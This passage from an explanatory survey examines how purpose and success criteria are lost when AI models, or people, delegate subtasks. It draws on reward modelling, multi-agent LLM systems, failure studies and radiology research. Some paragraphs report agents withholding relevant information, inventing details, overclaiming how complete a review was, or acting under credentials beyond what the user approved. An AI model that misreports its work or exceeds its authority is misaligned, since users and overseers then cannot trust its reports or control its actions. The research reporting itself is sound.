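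If the planner scored each reply as soon as she read it, a surveyor trained on those scores would learn to leave the limit out. When she hears "44 tonnes", she believes the surveyor has saved her 3,000. When she hears about the limit, she takes the detour she had already planned, so the reply seems worthless. Immediate scoring is therefore worse than the local check, which at least doesn't penalise the warning.

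In amplification, Christiano and colleagues use no outside reward. The model *X* only imitates the answers that the human *H* gives with *X*'s help. If *H* asks a copy of *X* about construction costs and then ignores the reply, this doesn't affect *X*'s training on cost questions. They count this as one advantage of copies over human teams, since each copy learns "exclusively to solve the problem they are given" and nobody has to manage incentives or office politics. But only *H* can correct a subquestion that doesn't serve its purpose. *H* can ask a better one next time, and *X* can learn from that example.

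*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which helper agents have a judge who knows more about the purpose. In ordinary reward modelling, a person judges what an AI agent has produced, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the agent trains to score well with the second model. When a product is too hard for a person to judge alone, the researchers suggest training simpler agents to help. For example, if an agent writes fantasy novels, reading every draft would take the person far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop.

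The person judges each piece of help, such as a plot summary, in relation to the novel it is meant to assess. This is more than a local check, because the person knows what the help is for. The learning algorithm, not the person, has to work out which of the writing agent's many choices made the novel good or bad, a problem known as credit assignment.

Leike and his co-authors compare the arrangement to a company in which managers set their employees' pay and are themselves paid according to how their team performs. A manager uses her employees' work, so she will notice if it arrives in the wrong format. But like the planner, she may reward a confident report that leaves out a fact she didn't know to expect.

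Leike and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk in their proposal. They write that the list of things to assess has to be exhaustive, because the agent might push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If nobody asks whether the novel's ending makes sense, training gives the writing agent no reason to write one that does. They suggest having one agent propose the list and another criticise it for omissions, or judging the list by real-world results. The paper reports no experiments on either method, and it leaves open whether helpers' mistakes grow from one level to the next.

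### Book summaries judged one passage at a time

OpenAI tried something close to this on a large scale. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary remained.

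A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense on its own, so the team also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as fitted within its limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Using the earlier text of the book instead worked less well, because so little of it fitted. The model therefore had a rough account of what had happened so far, but no indication of what would matter later.

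People judged each summary only against the text the model had just received, which above the lowest level was itself made of summaries. If a passage summary left out the clue that solves a murder, people did not mark down the chapter summary for omitting it. Each summary also had its own reward, so a poor summary of the whole book never lowered the rewards for the passage summaries that had made it poor.

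Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, scores that human-written summaries sometimes got too, but its average was far below that of the human writers. Its whole-book summaries scored well below its work on any of the separate tasks that produced them, which the team attributes to errors accumulating up the tree. More training on the upper levels didn't improve the whole-book summaries, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

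Some errors came from reading passages in isolation. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A judge with the same passage might well have accepted that answer. Other failures were omissions, including a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that left out his presidency. The team also worried about themes such as a slowly growing resentment, where each sign is too small to include in a chapter summary.

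Like Ought's experiment, this is mainly evidence about missing context. All the summarisers had the same purpose, and many errors had other causes, such as mixing up characters. A small side test comes closer to isolating the effect of purpose. The researchers added a question about the book to the prompt at every step of the tree, asking the model to answer it or summarise whatever was relevant. By the researchers' own judgement, 29 of 100 questions were answered correctly this way, compared with 10 of 100 when the model wrote an ordinary summary without the question. A short summary can't hold every detail, so including the question helps the model select the relevant ones. However, the researchers had to rerun the whole tree for each question.

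Local judging was attractive because it took much less time. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of the separate tasks. In the time needed for 100,000 judgments and sample summaries of passages, the team could have collected at most 2,000 summaries of whole books. A score for a whole book also wouldn't show which of 200 passage summaries had lost the clue.

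They considered a compromise in which judges would treat the lower summaries as aids and go back to the original text when something looked wrong. They expected this to reduce the build-up of errors, but it would have made the judges' task harder, and the models available couldn't read enough text at once.

### Credit for an answer that nobody used

Since then, researchers have begun training whole teams of language models on the final result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 papers, systems and benchmarks related to this kind of training. Such training raises an awkward question about helpers whose answers were true but made no difference to the result.

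Suppose the planner is about to cross the newer bridge when she hears from three helpers. Two independently report that the county has posted a 20-tonne limit. The third sends an accurate history of the bridge's repainting. She takes the detour and saves 47,000.

The simplest method gives every helper the same reward, so the third helper learns that paint histories are valuable. If the crane goes through the deck, a helper who gave the crane's weight correctly gets the same penalty as everyone else. These undeserved rewards and penalties average out over many jobs, but with many helpers that can take a very long time.

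A second method scores each reply by working out what would have happened without it. Leaving out the paint history changes nothing, so it gets zero, which seems right. But leaving out either warning also changes nothing, because the other would have been enough, so both of the useful helpers get zero too.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with the duplicate warnings. They average what each reply adds over every order in which the replies could have arrived. Whichever warning arrives first adds all the value, and each comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of 23,500 and the paint history still has a value of zero. The drawback is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation requires working out what the planner would have done with every possible subset of the replies. Three replies have 8 subsets, but 100 have more than 10³⁰, so anyone using the method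 at that scale has to estimate from a sample.

Under the last two methods, a true but unused answer earns zero, but the helper doesn't learn from this what to say instead. One remedy is to generate several replies to the same question, let the asker finish the job with each, and reward each reply by how its result compares with the average. If one version of the surveyor's reply happens to mention the limit, it will do far better than the rest. GRPO, a common training algorithm, is based on this kind of group comparison, and Zhang lists work that extends it to teams. The remedy requires many more finished jobs, and at least one reply has to contain the useful fact by chance.

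Few projects assign credit this finely. In Zhang's collection, 23 entries assign rewards or other training signals to individual agents, and two assign them to individual messages. Only one of those two explicitly estimates what would have happened with a different message. Zhang chose the entries by hand, so the counts describe only that collection.

In one of the largest published systems, Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI doesn't train the helpers at all. The model can direct up to 100 helpers through as many as 1,500 steps, according to Kimi's own announcement. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes training only the model that delegates, partly because whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each helper did. The delegating model uses the helpers' replies as it would use search results, without trying to improve them.

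Its reward has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first part rewards using helpers, because early in training the model tended to do everything itself. The second rewards subtasks that the helpers complete, which discourages the model from creating pointless ones just to collect the first reward. The third depends on the final result. The team reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so that eventually only the final result counts. A true but useless answer presumably counts as a completed subtask, so it would add to the delegating model's reward early in training but not later.

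Useless subtasks can also add almost nothing to a job's measured length. The Kimi Team limit that length, but they count only the slowest helper's steps at each stage. If one helper takes 30 steps to find something useful and another takes 20 to find something irrelevant, the stage's count is the same as it would be without the second helper.

On searches that gather many items, using a team of helpers raised the model's score from 72.8% when working alone to 79.0%, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of better questions from the effect of more workers. The training also depends on judging the final result, which is possible for a search with a known list of right answers but not for a transit plan whose success can't be judged for ten years.

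If the helpers don't change, the delegating model has to make up for whatever they leave out. In the crane example, the surveyor would keep giving design ratings to anyone who asked for them. The planner would lose money often enough to learn to ask whether the bridge will take 40 tonnes tomorrow.

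## What happens when language models delegate to other models

Kimi K2.5 is one of many systems in which a model writes the subquestions as well as the answers. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, all widely used programming tools, work in much the same way. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement they share. A lead model receives the user's request, works out what needs doing, and writes a task message for each piece it wants to hand over to a helper. The helper starts with only that message in its context, so it has seen none of the earlier conversation. It searches, reads files or runs programs, perhaps for dozens of steps, and then returns a short report. Several helpers can work at once, and the lead model's context stays short because it receives their reports rather than everything they read.

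Some systems attach background material to the message. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of models that writes machine-checked proofs. The lead model can give a helper a style guide or a list of statements known to be false, but the helper still can't see the lead model's conversation.

A formula in *RobotUse* (2026), which applies the arrangement to robots, shows what the lead model keeps:

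*H*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*ᵢ ⊕ (*g*ᵢ, *ρ*(*h*ᵢ))

*H*ᵢ is the lead model's history before it delegates, *g*ᵢ is the subgoal it sets, *h*ᵢ is everything the helper saw and did, and *ρ*(*h*ᵢ) is the helper's report. The symbol ⊕ means appending. Anything in *h*ᵢ that the helper leaves out of its report never reaches the lead model.

Suppose a user tells a lead model about the 40-tonne crane and asks whether it should cross the bridge. The lead model writes to a helper, "Find the rated load of the bridge." This message leaves out the purpose and the criterion that the figure must apply tomorrow. The helper opens the county's website, scrolls past a notice about a temporary limit, finds the design rating and reports 44 tonnes. The notice is now in the helper's history, where nobody will look at it again. If the helper had delegated the question to another helper, information could also have been lost in one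 more message and one more report.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) documents losses like these in web search. Lead models get no information about failed searches unless the helpers report them, so a helper that found nothing may look the same to the lead model as one that couldn't open the right page. Lead models also packed several subtasks into one message, and sometimes added details to a question without having any evidence for them. An invented detail is a false presupposition, and a helper with no other information may answer as though it were true.

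Lead models sometimes reject correct answers too. In one run, a helper correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the lead model thought it was 2022 and concluded that the helper was wrong. A better task message would not have prevented this error.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, a commercial product in which a lead model plans a search and usually starts three to five helpers at once. At first, the lead model could send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

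The helper that studied 2021 got the scope of the question wrong, which is an easy mistake for a helper that hasn't been told why the question was asked. The duplicated searches had a different cause. Both helpers may have correctly interpreted what the user wanted, and explaining it again would not have stopped them from searching the same places. Assigning manufacturers to one and shipping to the other would have prevented the duplication, even if neither had been told who was asking.

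Anthropic responded by teaching the lead model to write fuller messages. Each helper needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. The last three are success criteria. The objective is what the helper should find out, but none of the four explicitly includes the reason for asking.

A lead model could therefore fill in all four and still leave out the purpose. It might ask for the main causes of the current chip shortage, in a table with a source for each, using company filings and trade news and ignoring anything before 2025. The user behind that request could be a carmaker deciding whether to stockpile a particular controller, or an investor considering buying shares in a chip factory. The carmaker needs to know how long that controller takes to arrive, which a good table of causes might not include.

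Some criteria became clear only when people used the system. Human testers noticed that early versions chose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, so Anthropic added guidance on the quality of sources. Agents also kept searching after they had enough information. The lead model's prompt now contains rough limits on effort, such as one helper and 3 to 10 tool calls (single searches, for example) for a simple fact. These limits give helpers a stopping point, but a crude one, because how much searching is enough depends on what the user will do with the answer.

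With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 models helping, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. The test didn't compare long task messages with short ones, so it doesn't show how much the better instructions contributed. Much of the gain may come from more searching. Systems of this kind use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, whereas a single agent uses about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also says that a single prompt change early in development might raise success from 30% to 80%, but it gives no before-and-after figures for the task descriptions.

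Other instructions for lead models call for more criteria. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every message state the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the return format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. This brief is nearly complete but omits the purpose. The prompt in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tells the lead model to send a specific subtask with "relevant context", which leaves the model to decide whether the reason for asking is relevant. Ding and colleagues use a prompt that calls for the motivation and rationale of each subtask as well as its background and acceptance criteria, but they do not compare it with a prompt that leaves out the motivation.

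### What counts of failures include

Examining failed runs is another way to find out how much trouble missing purposes cause. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven systems in which several models work together. They studied 150 of the records closely and identified 14 types of failure. Human experts applied these categories consistently, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the larger collection automatically, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

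The types fall into three groups. Problems with the design of the system make up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and poor checking of the work 23.5%. These are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several. Four types come closest to a missing purpose or missing criteria:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Would knowing the purpose have helped? |
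|---|---|---|
| Not following the task specification | 11.8% | Perhaps not, since the agent had the specification |
| Straying from the task | 7.4% | Sometimes, though an agent can know the goal and still wander off |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Often, because there would have been less to ask |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | Yes, if the agent didn't realise that the information mattered |

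The last column is a judgment based on what each type covers, because Cemri and colleagues did not record whether an agent had information about the purpose. The bottom three rows add up to about 15%, but the share of failures caused by lost purpose could be higher or lower, because some of those failures have other causes and some true but useless answers leave nothing in the record that looks like a mistake. The share for withheld information may be tiny partly because it is hard to spot. In the bridge example, a labeller would have to pick out the county's notice from everything the helper had read, and realise that it mattered to a crane that was never mentioned to the helper.

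Cemri and colleagues also added a step that checks the work against the task's overall objective, which a local check can't do, and reported an improvement of 15.6%.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses the same labels, along with a count of how many times the agents in each run passed work to one another, to estimate how often handoffs fail. It estimates that 97.7% of handoffs go well under a narrow definition of failure, which covers straying from the task and ignoring another agent's input. Under a wider definition, which covers all misalignment between agents and any disregard of the task or role specification, 94.4% go well. If handoffs failed independently, all the handoffs in a chain of ten would go well 79% of the time under the narrow definition and 56% under the wider one.

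Those estimates are shaky. They exclude 597 runs from a system called AG2, because nearly all of its records fail to show where one speaker hands over to another. Only one of the remaining systems clearly shows the expected increase in failures with more handoffs. The calculation also treats a misdirected helper's work as a total loss, although some of it is usually usable. Still, the estimates are based on some data, unlike the one in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). That paper calculates that a chain of ten agents loses 26.3% of the user's original intent, but the figure follows from an assumed 3% loss per handoff that nobody measured.

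Teams of models also fail in other ways. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office work, distinguishes delegation that never happened, delegation with too little information and delegation in the wrong order. In one run, an agent asked for its code to be tested before creating the branch that the tester needed. In another, a helper asked for the article text missing from the message it had received, but the delegating process ended without sending it. The helper lacked the text but may still have known what the article was for.

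Models that debate a question often fail as a group, even though each one sees the full question and so has its purpose. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 3,543 of 7,300 debated tasks ended in a wrong answer. The models stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of a sample of successful ones. Letting the models look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Giving them explicit roles made no detectable difference.

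### Experiments on what the helper is told

To separate a missing purpose from these other causes, an experimenter has to send different messages about the same task and compare the results. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. In its system, the lead model delegates all the work, creating a helper for each subtask by choosing an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model.

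One experiment used 50 tasks from GAIA, a collection of practical questions that require several steps of searching, reading files and reasoning. Some helpers received only the instruction. Others also received the lead model's whole history, or a version of it that the lead model had selected and condensed. All helpers used the same model, tools and general prompt.

| What the helper received | Easiest tasks solved (of 19) | Middle tasks solved (of 27) | Hardest tasks solved (of 4) | Total (of 50) |
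|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 |
| Instruction and whole history | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 |
| Instruction and selected history | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 |

These counts are calculated from the percentages that Ruan and colleagues give for each difficulty level. The paper reports averages of 86%, 84% and 96%, but those percentages average 84%, 84% and 92%.

Sending the whole history was no better than sending none, while sending selected history led to only four more solved tasks. Even if those were the only four tasks on which the results differed, all four would favor the same method by luck alone one time in eight.

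We also learn little about purpose from the experiment, because it compares helpers given different amounts of evidence from earlier steps. Ruan and colleagues define the instruction as stating the current objective and its success criteria, so even the helpers with no history were supposed to have both. They blame those helpers' failures on missing details from earlier steps, and the failures of the helpers with the whole history on irrelevant material.

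Other experiments have one model take over another's unfinished work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) sets out a design with 739 tasks for GPT-5.4. The new model receives the end of the earlier transcript, a prose summary, structured notes or the full history, with the transcript excerpt and the summary matched in length to the notes. It also receives the original request in every case, so it always knows the goal. The second model also had the original request in an experiment by KC and Budathoki, which *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises. Handover notes saved the second model work on a coding task, but had a smaller effect on whether it solved the task, and the effect varied between models.

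Two experiments have looked more directly at success criteria. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) follows binding requirements through handoffs in 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In every run, the model had recognised the requirement when it could see the full context, so any later failure can't be explained by the model never having understood it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studies handoffs that keep facts but lose the rules attached to them, as if the surveyor's figure arrived without the note that it applies only in dry weather. It compares five ways of handing over, from a free summary to a form with separate fields for facts and for the rules on using them. Both experiments start from a rule that is already written down, so they don't cover criteria that the asker never thought to mention.

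Other experiments vary whether a model delegates at all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers 1,200 runs with six models. The model had to use helpers in half of the runs and could not use them in the rest. Models with helpers read more of the material and reported more of the items that the researchers had hidden in it. When they didn't read everything, though, their reports could still mislead readers about how complete the review was.

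Ding and colleagues gave the lead model an ideal plan for each task, which specified when to delegate, which kinds of helper to use and what each should do. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the plans closely but solved only about as many tasks as it did alone, and each solved task cost about three times as much.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of stating the purpose. To do that, an experiment could keep the subquestion and the evidence fixed and add a sentence explaining why the lead model is asking. A comparison group would get a sentence of the same length that explains nothing. The most useful answer to each subquestion would need to depend on the purpose, and the score would need to reflect whether the lead model made the right final decision, because "44 tonnes" is an accurate report in either case. The nearest result is still the 2021 side test by Wu and colleagues, in which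 a version of GPT-3 answered more questions about a book when it saw the question at every step.

### Whether stronger models need shorter briefs

A more capable helper might need less explanation because it is better at guessing what people usually want. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Doing so would require giving briefs of different lengths to helpers of different ability, on tasks where the purpose matters.

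*AgentBaton* (2026) reports the most closely related measurements. The researchers stopped recorded runs 30% or 75% of the way through, restored the files from that point and let a different model continue. They passed on the earlier model's history either as a log file or directly in the new model's context. When a stronger model took over from a cheaper one, the log file generally worked at least as well as putting the history in context, and in most cases cost much less.

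When a cheaper model took over from GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3, it usually did better with the history in its context. When it took over from GPT-5.6 Sol, it did better with the log file in three of four comparisons. The researchers suggest this may be partly because GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so its history contains less for the next model to use. Models can still consult a log file, so the results for strong models may mean that they are good at finding the information they need, not that they could do without it.

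More capable models haven't eliminated the losses either. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tested agents that had to work something out for themselves before passing it on, and found a loss in all six models, from two providers. Such losses might affect purposes as well as findings, because a lead model that hasn't yet worked out what the user needs can't explain it to a helper.

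The lead model's ability clearly matters. Ruan and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the helper and found that the system solved 80% of GAIA tasks when Gemini 3 Flash also led, and 57% when the much smaller Qwen3-8B led. Training Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 examples of good delegation raised its result to 68%. But a lead model also chooses the subtasks and decides when to try again. The trained version made 56% more attempts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better messages.

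Strong models aren't always good at delegating. In Ding and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used helpers on 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for them, and was less successful with helpers than without. Kimi K3 delegated much less often, and with helpers it solved more tasks at a lower cost than it did alone.

### Delegation protocols

In all these systems, one developer controls both the lead model and the helpers. Some researchers are working on rules for agents that belong to different people or companies. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, set out Google DeepMind's framework for this. They define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, which also covers the transfer of authority and responsibility, clear roles and boundaries, trust between the parties, and "clarity of intent". (*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) describes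 their paper as an empirical study, but it is a conceptual framework.)

Two of the properties they use to describe tasks affect how much a brief has to contain. Contextuality is how much background someone needs to do the task well, and subjectivity is how far success depends on preference. They expect a strict contract to work for objective tasks, but a task like designing an attractive logo usually needs a person to say what they value and give repeated feedback. Sharing more context also exposes more private information, so they note that tasks needing little context are easier to hand to agents the asker trusts less.

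Tomašev and colleagues use research on human organisations to explain why requests go wrong. Experienced people overestimate what their juniors know and so leave things out, while the juniors may be reluctant to question a request. People also have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that they carry out without thinking about them. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a small misunderstanding of what A wanted can pass from B to C because nobody questions it.

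They suggest that agents should notice when a request is harmless but ambiguous, and challenge it or ask a person to confirm it. This might have helped the planner when she asked about removing the counterweight, but probably not when she asked for the bridge's rating, because that question looks ordinary.

More technical proposals deal mainly with failure and permission. *Safe Bilevel Delegation* describes the LLM Delegate Protocol, which defines types of failure and has agents agree on contracts that state what happens when a task fails. A helper that correctly reports the design rating hasn't failed under such a contract unless the contract also specifies what the rating is for.

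*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can have permission to do something the user didn't intend. A lead model summarises the user's task and gives a helper part of the summary. The helper then uses a tool with credentials that identify the software but not the user. The action passes every security check, although it may have little to do with what the user approved. Most early proposals for preventing this would require each agent to pass on narrower permissions than it received, tie them to a particular task, and keep a record of the chain of delegation. There is no agreed way yet to describe a task's scope so that software can apply it and the user can understand it.

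Narrowing permissions at every step makes sense, because a helper that only has to look up a bridge shouldn't be able to book a lorry. But the purpose can't always be narrowed in the same way. That helper may need as much information about the crane as the lead model does, even though it needs far fewer permissions.

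## How much of the purpose has to be passed on

Studies of radiologists have already come close to the missing experiment, in which the question and the evidence stay the same and only the explanation changes. When a doctor requests a scan, a radiologist reads the images and writes a report. The doctor may describe the patient's symptoms and what she hopes to find out, or she may write little more than which part of the body to scan. Researchers can therefore show a radiologist the same images twice, with and without that information, and check both reports against what was wrong with the patient.

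Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, found 16 articles that used this design. Overall, readers were more accurate when they had the clinical information, and none of the articles showed a significant loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible invented information, possibly because real requests are less clear than invented ones.

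*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) updated the evidence with 20 studies published between 1963 and 2019. Sixteen of them measured accuracy. Most of those found an improvement, and two found no change. The studies were generally not very strong, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on a standard quality checklist.

Most of this research doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the purpose, because a patient's history is evidence about the diagnosis as well as an explanation of why the X-ray was requested. If a radiologist hears that someone has had a fever and a cough for a week, pneumonia becomes more likely before he looks at the X-ray. Similarly, if the planner had told the surveyor about the crane and also about a flood that might have weakened the bridge, a better answer could have come from either piece of information.

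### Asking for the finding

Three of the studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed come closer, because they look at whether the request contained the doctor's actual question.

In the cleanest of them, Aubin and colleagues (2010) had six radiologists read the same 79 MRI scans of the neck twice. The first time, they knew only the patients' symptoms, and none of their reports described the vertebral arteries, which run up through the bones of the neck. The second time, the request asked them to describe those arteries and defined what would count as an abnormal one, and every radiologist did so. A surgeon planning to operate on the neck would want to know where the arteries ran, but checking the first reports against the first requests would not have revealed the omission.

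This is strong evidence that radiologists report what they are asked to report. But the request named the finding to report, so it supplied a success criterion more than a purpose. To test the effect of stating a purpose, Aubin and colleagues would have needed to write something like "we are planning an operation on the neck" and see whether the radiologists thought of the arteries on their own.

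Cohen and Ellett (2012) looked at X-rays of children who had feeding tubes running through the nose to the stomach. When the request explained that the tube was new and that the doctor wanted to know where its tip was, the report gave the tip's position in 134 of 141 cases (95%). When the request didn't mention this, the report did so in only 4 of 13 cases (31%). The explanation takes about ten words and includes both the reason for the X-ray and the finding needed. The comparison group of 13 is small, though, and the study scored only 3 out of 9 for quality.

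Qureishi and colleagues (2014) studied a hospital department that introduced a guideline on what doctors should include when requesting a scan of the bone around the ear. The share of scan reports that gave a diagnosis or ruled out an important complication rose from 52% to 94%. The study had the highest quality score in the review, 7 out of 9, but it compared different patients before and after the guideline, so other changes in the department may have contributed to the rise.

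### A little of the right information

Castillo and colleagues contrast the ear guideline with the one used by Cooperstein and colleagues (1990), who gave five radiologists a general clinical history with 247 chest X-rays. The history made no significant difference to the radiologists' accuracy. It followed a template that would have suited any examination, while the ear guideline listed what mattered for one kind of scan. The contrast is only suggestive, because the studies are more than twenty years apart and used different kinds of image.

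Other results in the review support the same conclusion, though. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992) gave seven radiologists 50 X-rays of injured limbs. With a description such as "injured hand", they got 253 of 350 readings right. When they knew exactly where the patient's symptoms were, they got 281 right. Sarwar and colleagues (2014) marked the most painful spot on a drawing of the foot, and seven radiologists found 73% of subtle fractures instead of 67%. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms and averaged 50 seconds per reading instead of 53. A mark on a drawing shows the radiologist where to look but conveys very little about why anyone wants the X-ray.

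Timing matters as well as content. Berbaum and colleagues (1994) gave nine radiologists X-rays of children and scored their readings on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists scored 0.675 without the patient's history, 0.745 when they read it before looking at the image, and 0.693 when they got it afterwards. The last score was not significantly better than the score without a history.

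That result is awkward for amplification, in which the human applies the standard for a good answer when the subanswers come back. If language models resemble radiologists in this respect, introducing the purpose at that stage is too late to affect what the answerer noticed. If a helper scrolled past a county notice while looking for the design rating, the notice will not be in its report, even if the lead model has the full context of the decision.

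Passing on the purpose doesn't always improve accuracy. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared scan requests with and without relevant information about a possible stroke. On CT scans, radiologists were right 59% of the time with the information and 47% without it. On MRI scans, they detected about 95% of strokes either way. Berbaum and colleagues found that a tentative diagnosis helped radiologists detect complex abnormalities in the chest but not simple nodules. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* cites work by Millet and colleagues on abdominal CT scans, in which missing clinical information didn't reduce accuracy.

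One explanation is that radiologists need less help when a finding is easy to see, though this applies only to detecting it. The radiologists in Aubin's study did not have to detect the arteries, and they still left them out of every report until someone asked. An answerer uses the purpose to interpret uncertain evidence and to choose what to report. Better images or a stronger model might make the purpose less necessary for interpreting evidence without making it any easier to choose what to report.

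Experience may also reduce the need. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* compares three radiologists who read scans from 84 people, 64 of whom had cancer. The accuracy of the radiologist with one year's experience in finding the primary tumour rose from 70% to 86% with clinical information. The radiologists with 10 and 15 years' experience gained six and seven percentage points, and neither gain was statistically significant on its own. But the least experienced reader had the most room to improve, and with only one person at each level, we can't separate experience from individual skill. The study is still the closest thing here to evidence that more capable answerers can manage with shorter briefs.

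A wrong brief can be worse than none. Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) had radiologists report on CT scans knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, then showed them the request. The radiologists changed 19 of 100 reports, mostly for the better. In five cases the request contained incorrect information, and in three of those the report became less accurate. Even accurate information can bias a reader, and *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that a simple comparison may make prior information look helpful when it does harm.

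### What askers leave out

Doctors who ask for help tend to pass on facts about the patient more often than their reason for asking. McPhee, Lo and colleagues (1984), in *How good is communication between primary care physicians and subspecialty consultants?*, followed 464 consecutive referrals to specialists from 27 practitioners. The practitioners gave background information about the patient in 98% of cases but stated the purpose in only 76%. They contacted the specialist directly in 9%, so most specialists who didn't know the purpose had to work it out from the paperwork.

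Lee, Pappius and Goldman (1983) found that in 14% of the consultations they studied within a hospital, the requesting doctor and the consultant completely disagreed about both the reason for the consultation and the main clinical issue. Such a consultant can write a careful and correct opinion on a question the requesting doctor hadn't asked. The 14% includes only complete disagreements, so it would exclude cases where the consultant understood the problem but not what the other doctor was trying to decide.

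Often the asker has the missing information but doesn't send it. Lacson and colleagues (2018), also in the radiology review, compared 315 scan requests with the doctors' own notes. Of the requests, 43% were incomplete or inaccurate in a way that might have affected how a radiologist read the scan. Doshi and colleagues (2017) filled some of the gaps by giving patients a short questionnaire about their symptoms, past operations and where it hurt. With the answers, one radiologist found the cause of abdominal pain in seven more patients out of 100, and another found it in four more.

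Castillo and colleagues suspect that electronic health records have made doctors less careful about requests, because they assume the radiologist can look everything up. *Association between radiological CDSS availability and quality of imaging referrals* describes the result as "information starvation", in which radiologists spend extra time fetching files or contacting the referring doctor. Looking things up works for facts such as an earlier operation, but less well for the doctor's reason for wanting the scan if she never wrote it down. Ought's pointers have the same limitation.

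Specialists often feel able to answer anyway. In *Development of eConsult reflective learning tools for healthcare providers*, specialists assessed written questions that family doctors and other primary care providers had sent them. About 80% thought the request contained enough information, and roughly two-thirds of those who found the question unclear said they could still answer it. They may have been right, because experienced people are good at guessing what a colleague needs. But these are the specialists' own judgments, and specialists can be wrong about whether they can answer a question, as the surveyor who replied "44 tonnes" would have been.

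People who hire strangers for small online jobs leave out even more. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters post short tasks and can refuse to pay for work they consider unsatisfactory. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, checked 135 tasks from different requesters against common advice on writing instructions. Most requesters followed most of the advice, and 81% clearly explained what the worker should enter, but 77% did not explain how they would decide whether to accept the work.

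### When the answerer has to guess

The simplest remedy would be to let answerers use their common sense. Manam and Quinn (2018) tested how well this works in *WingIt*. They wrote 34 small web-search tasks and planted 65 ambiguities in them. In one task, workers had to find when "the" Harry Potter film came out, with no film or country specified. Manam and Quinn randomly assigned the 304 workers to five versions of the system, which differed in what workers could do about an unclear instruction.

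| What workers could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing except answer | 39% |
| Post a question with their best guess at the reply, and carry on | 41% |
| Edit the instructions to match their best guess, and carry on | 40% |
| Post a question and a guess, and wait for the requester to confirm or correct it | 63% |
| Edit the instructions, and wait for the requester to confirm or correct them | 64% |

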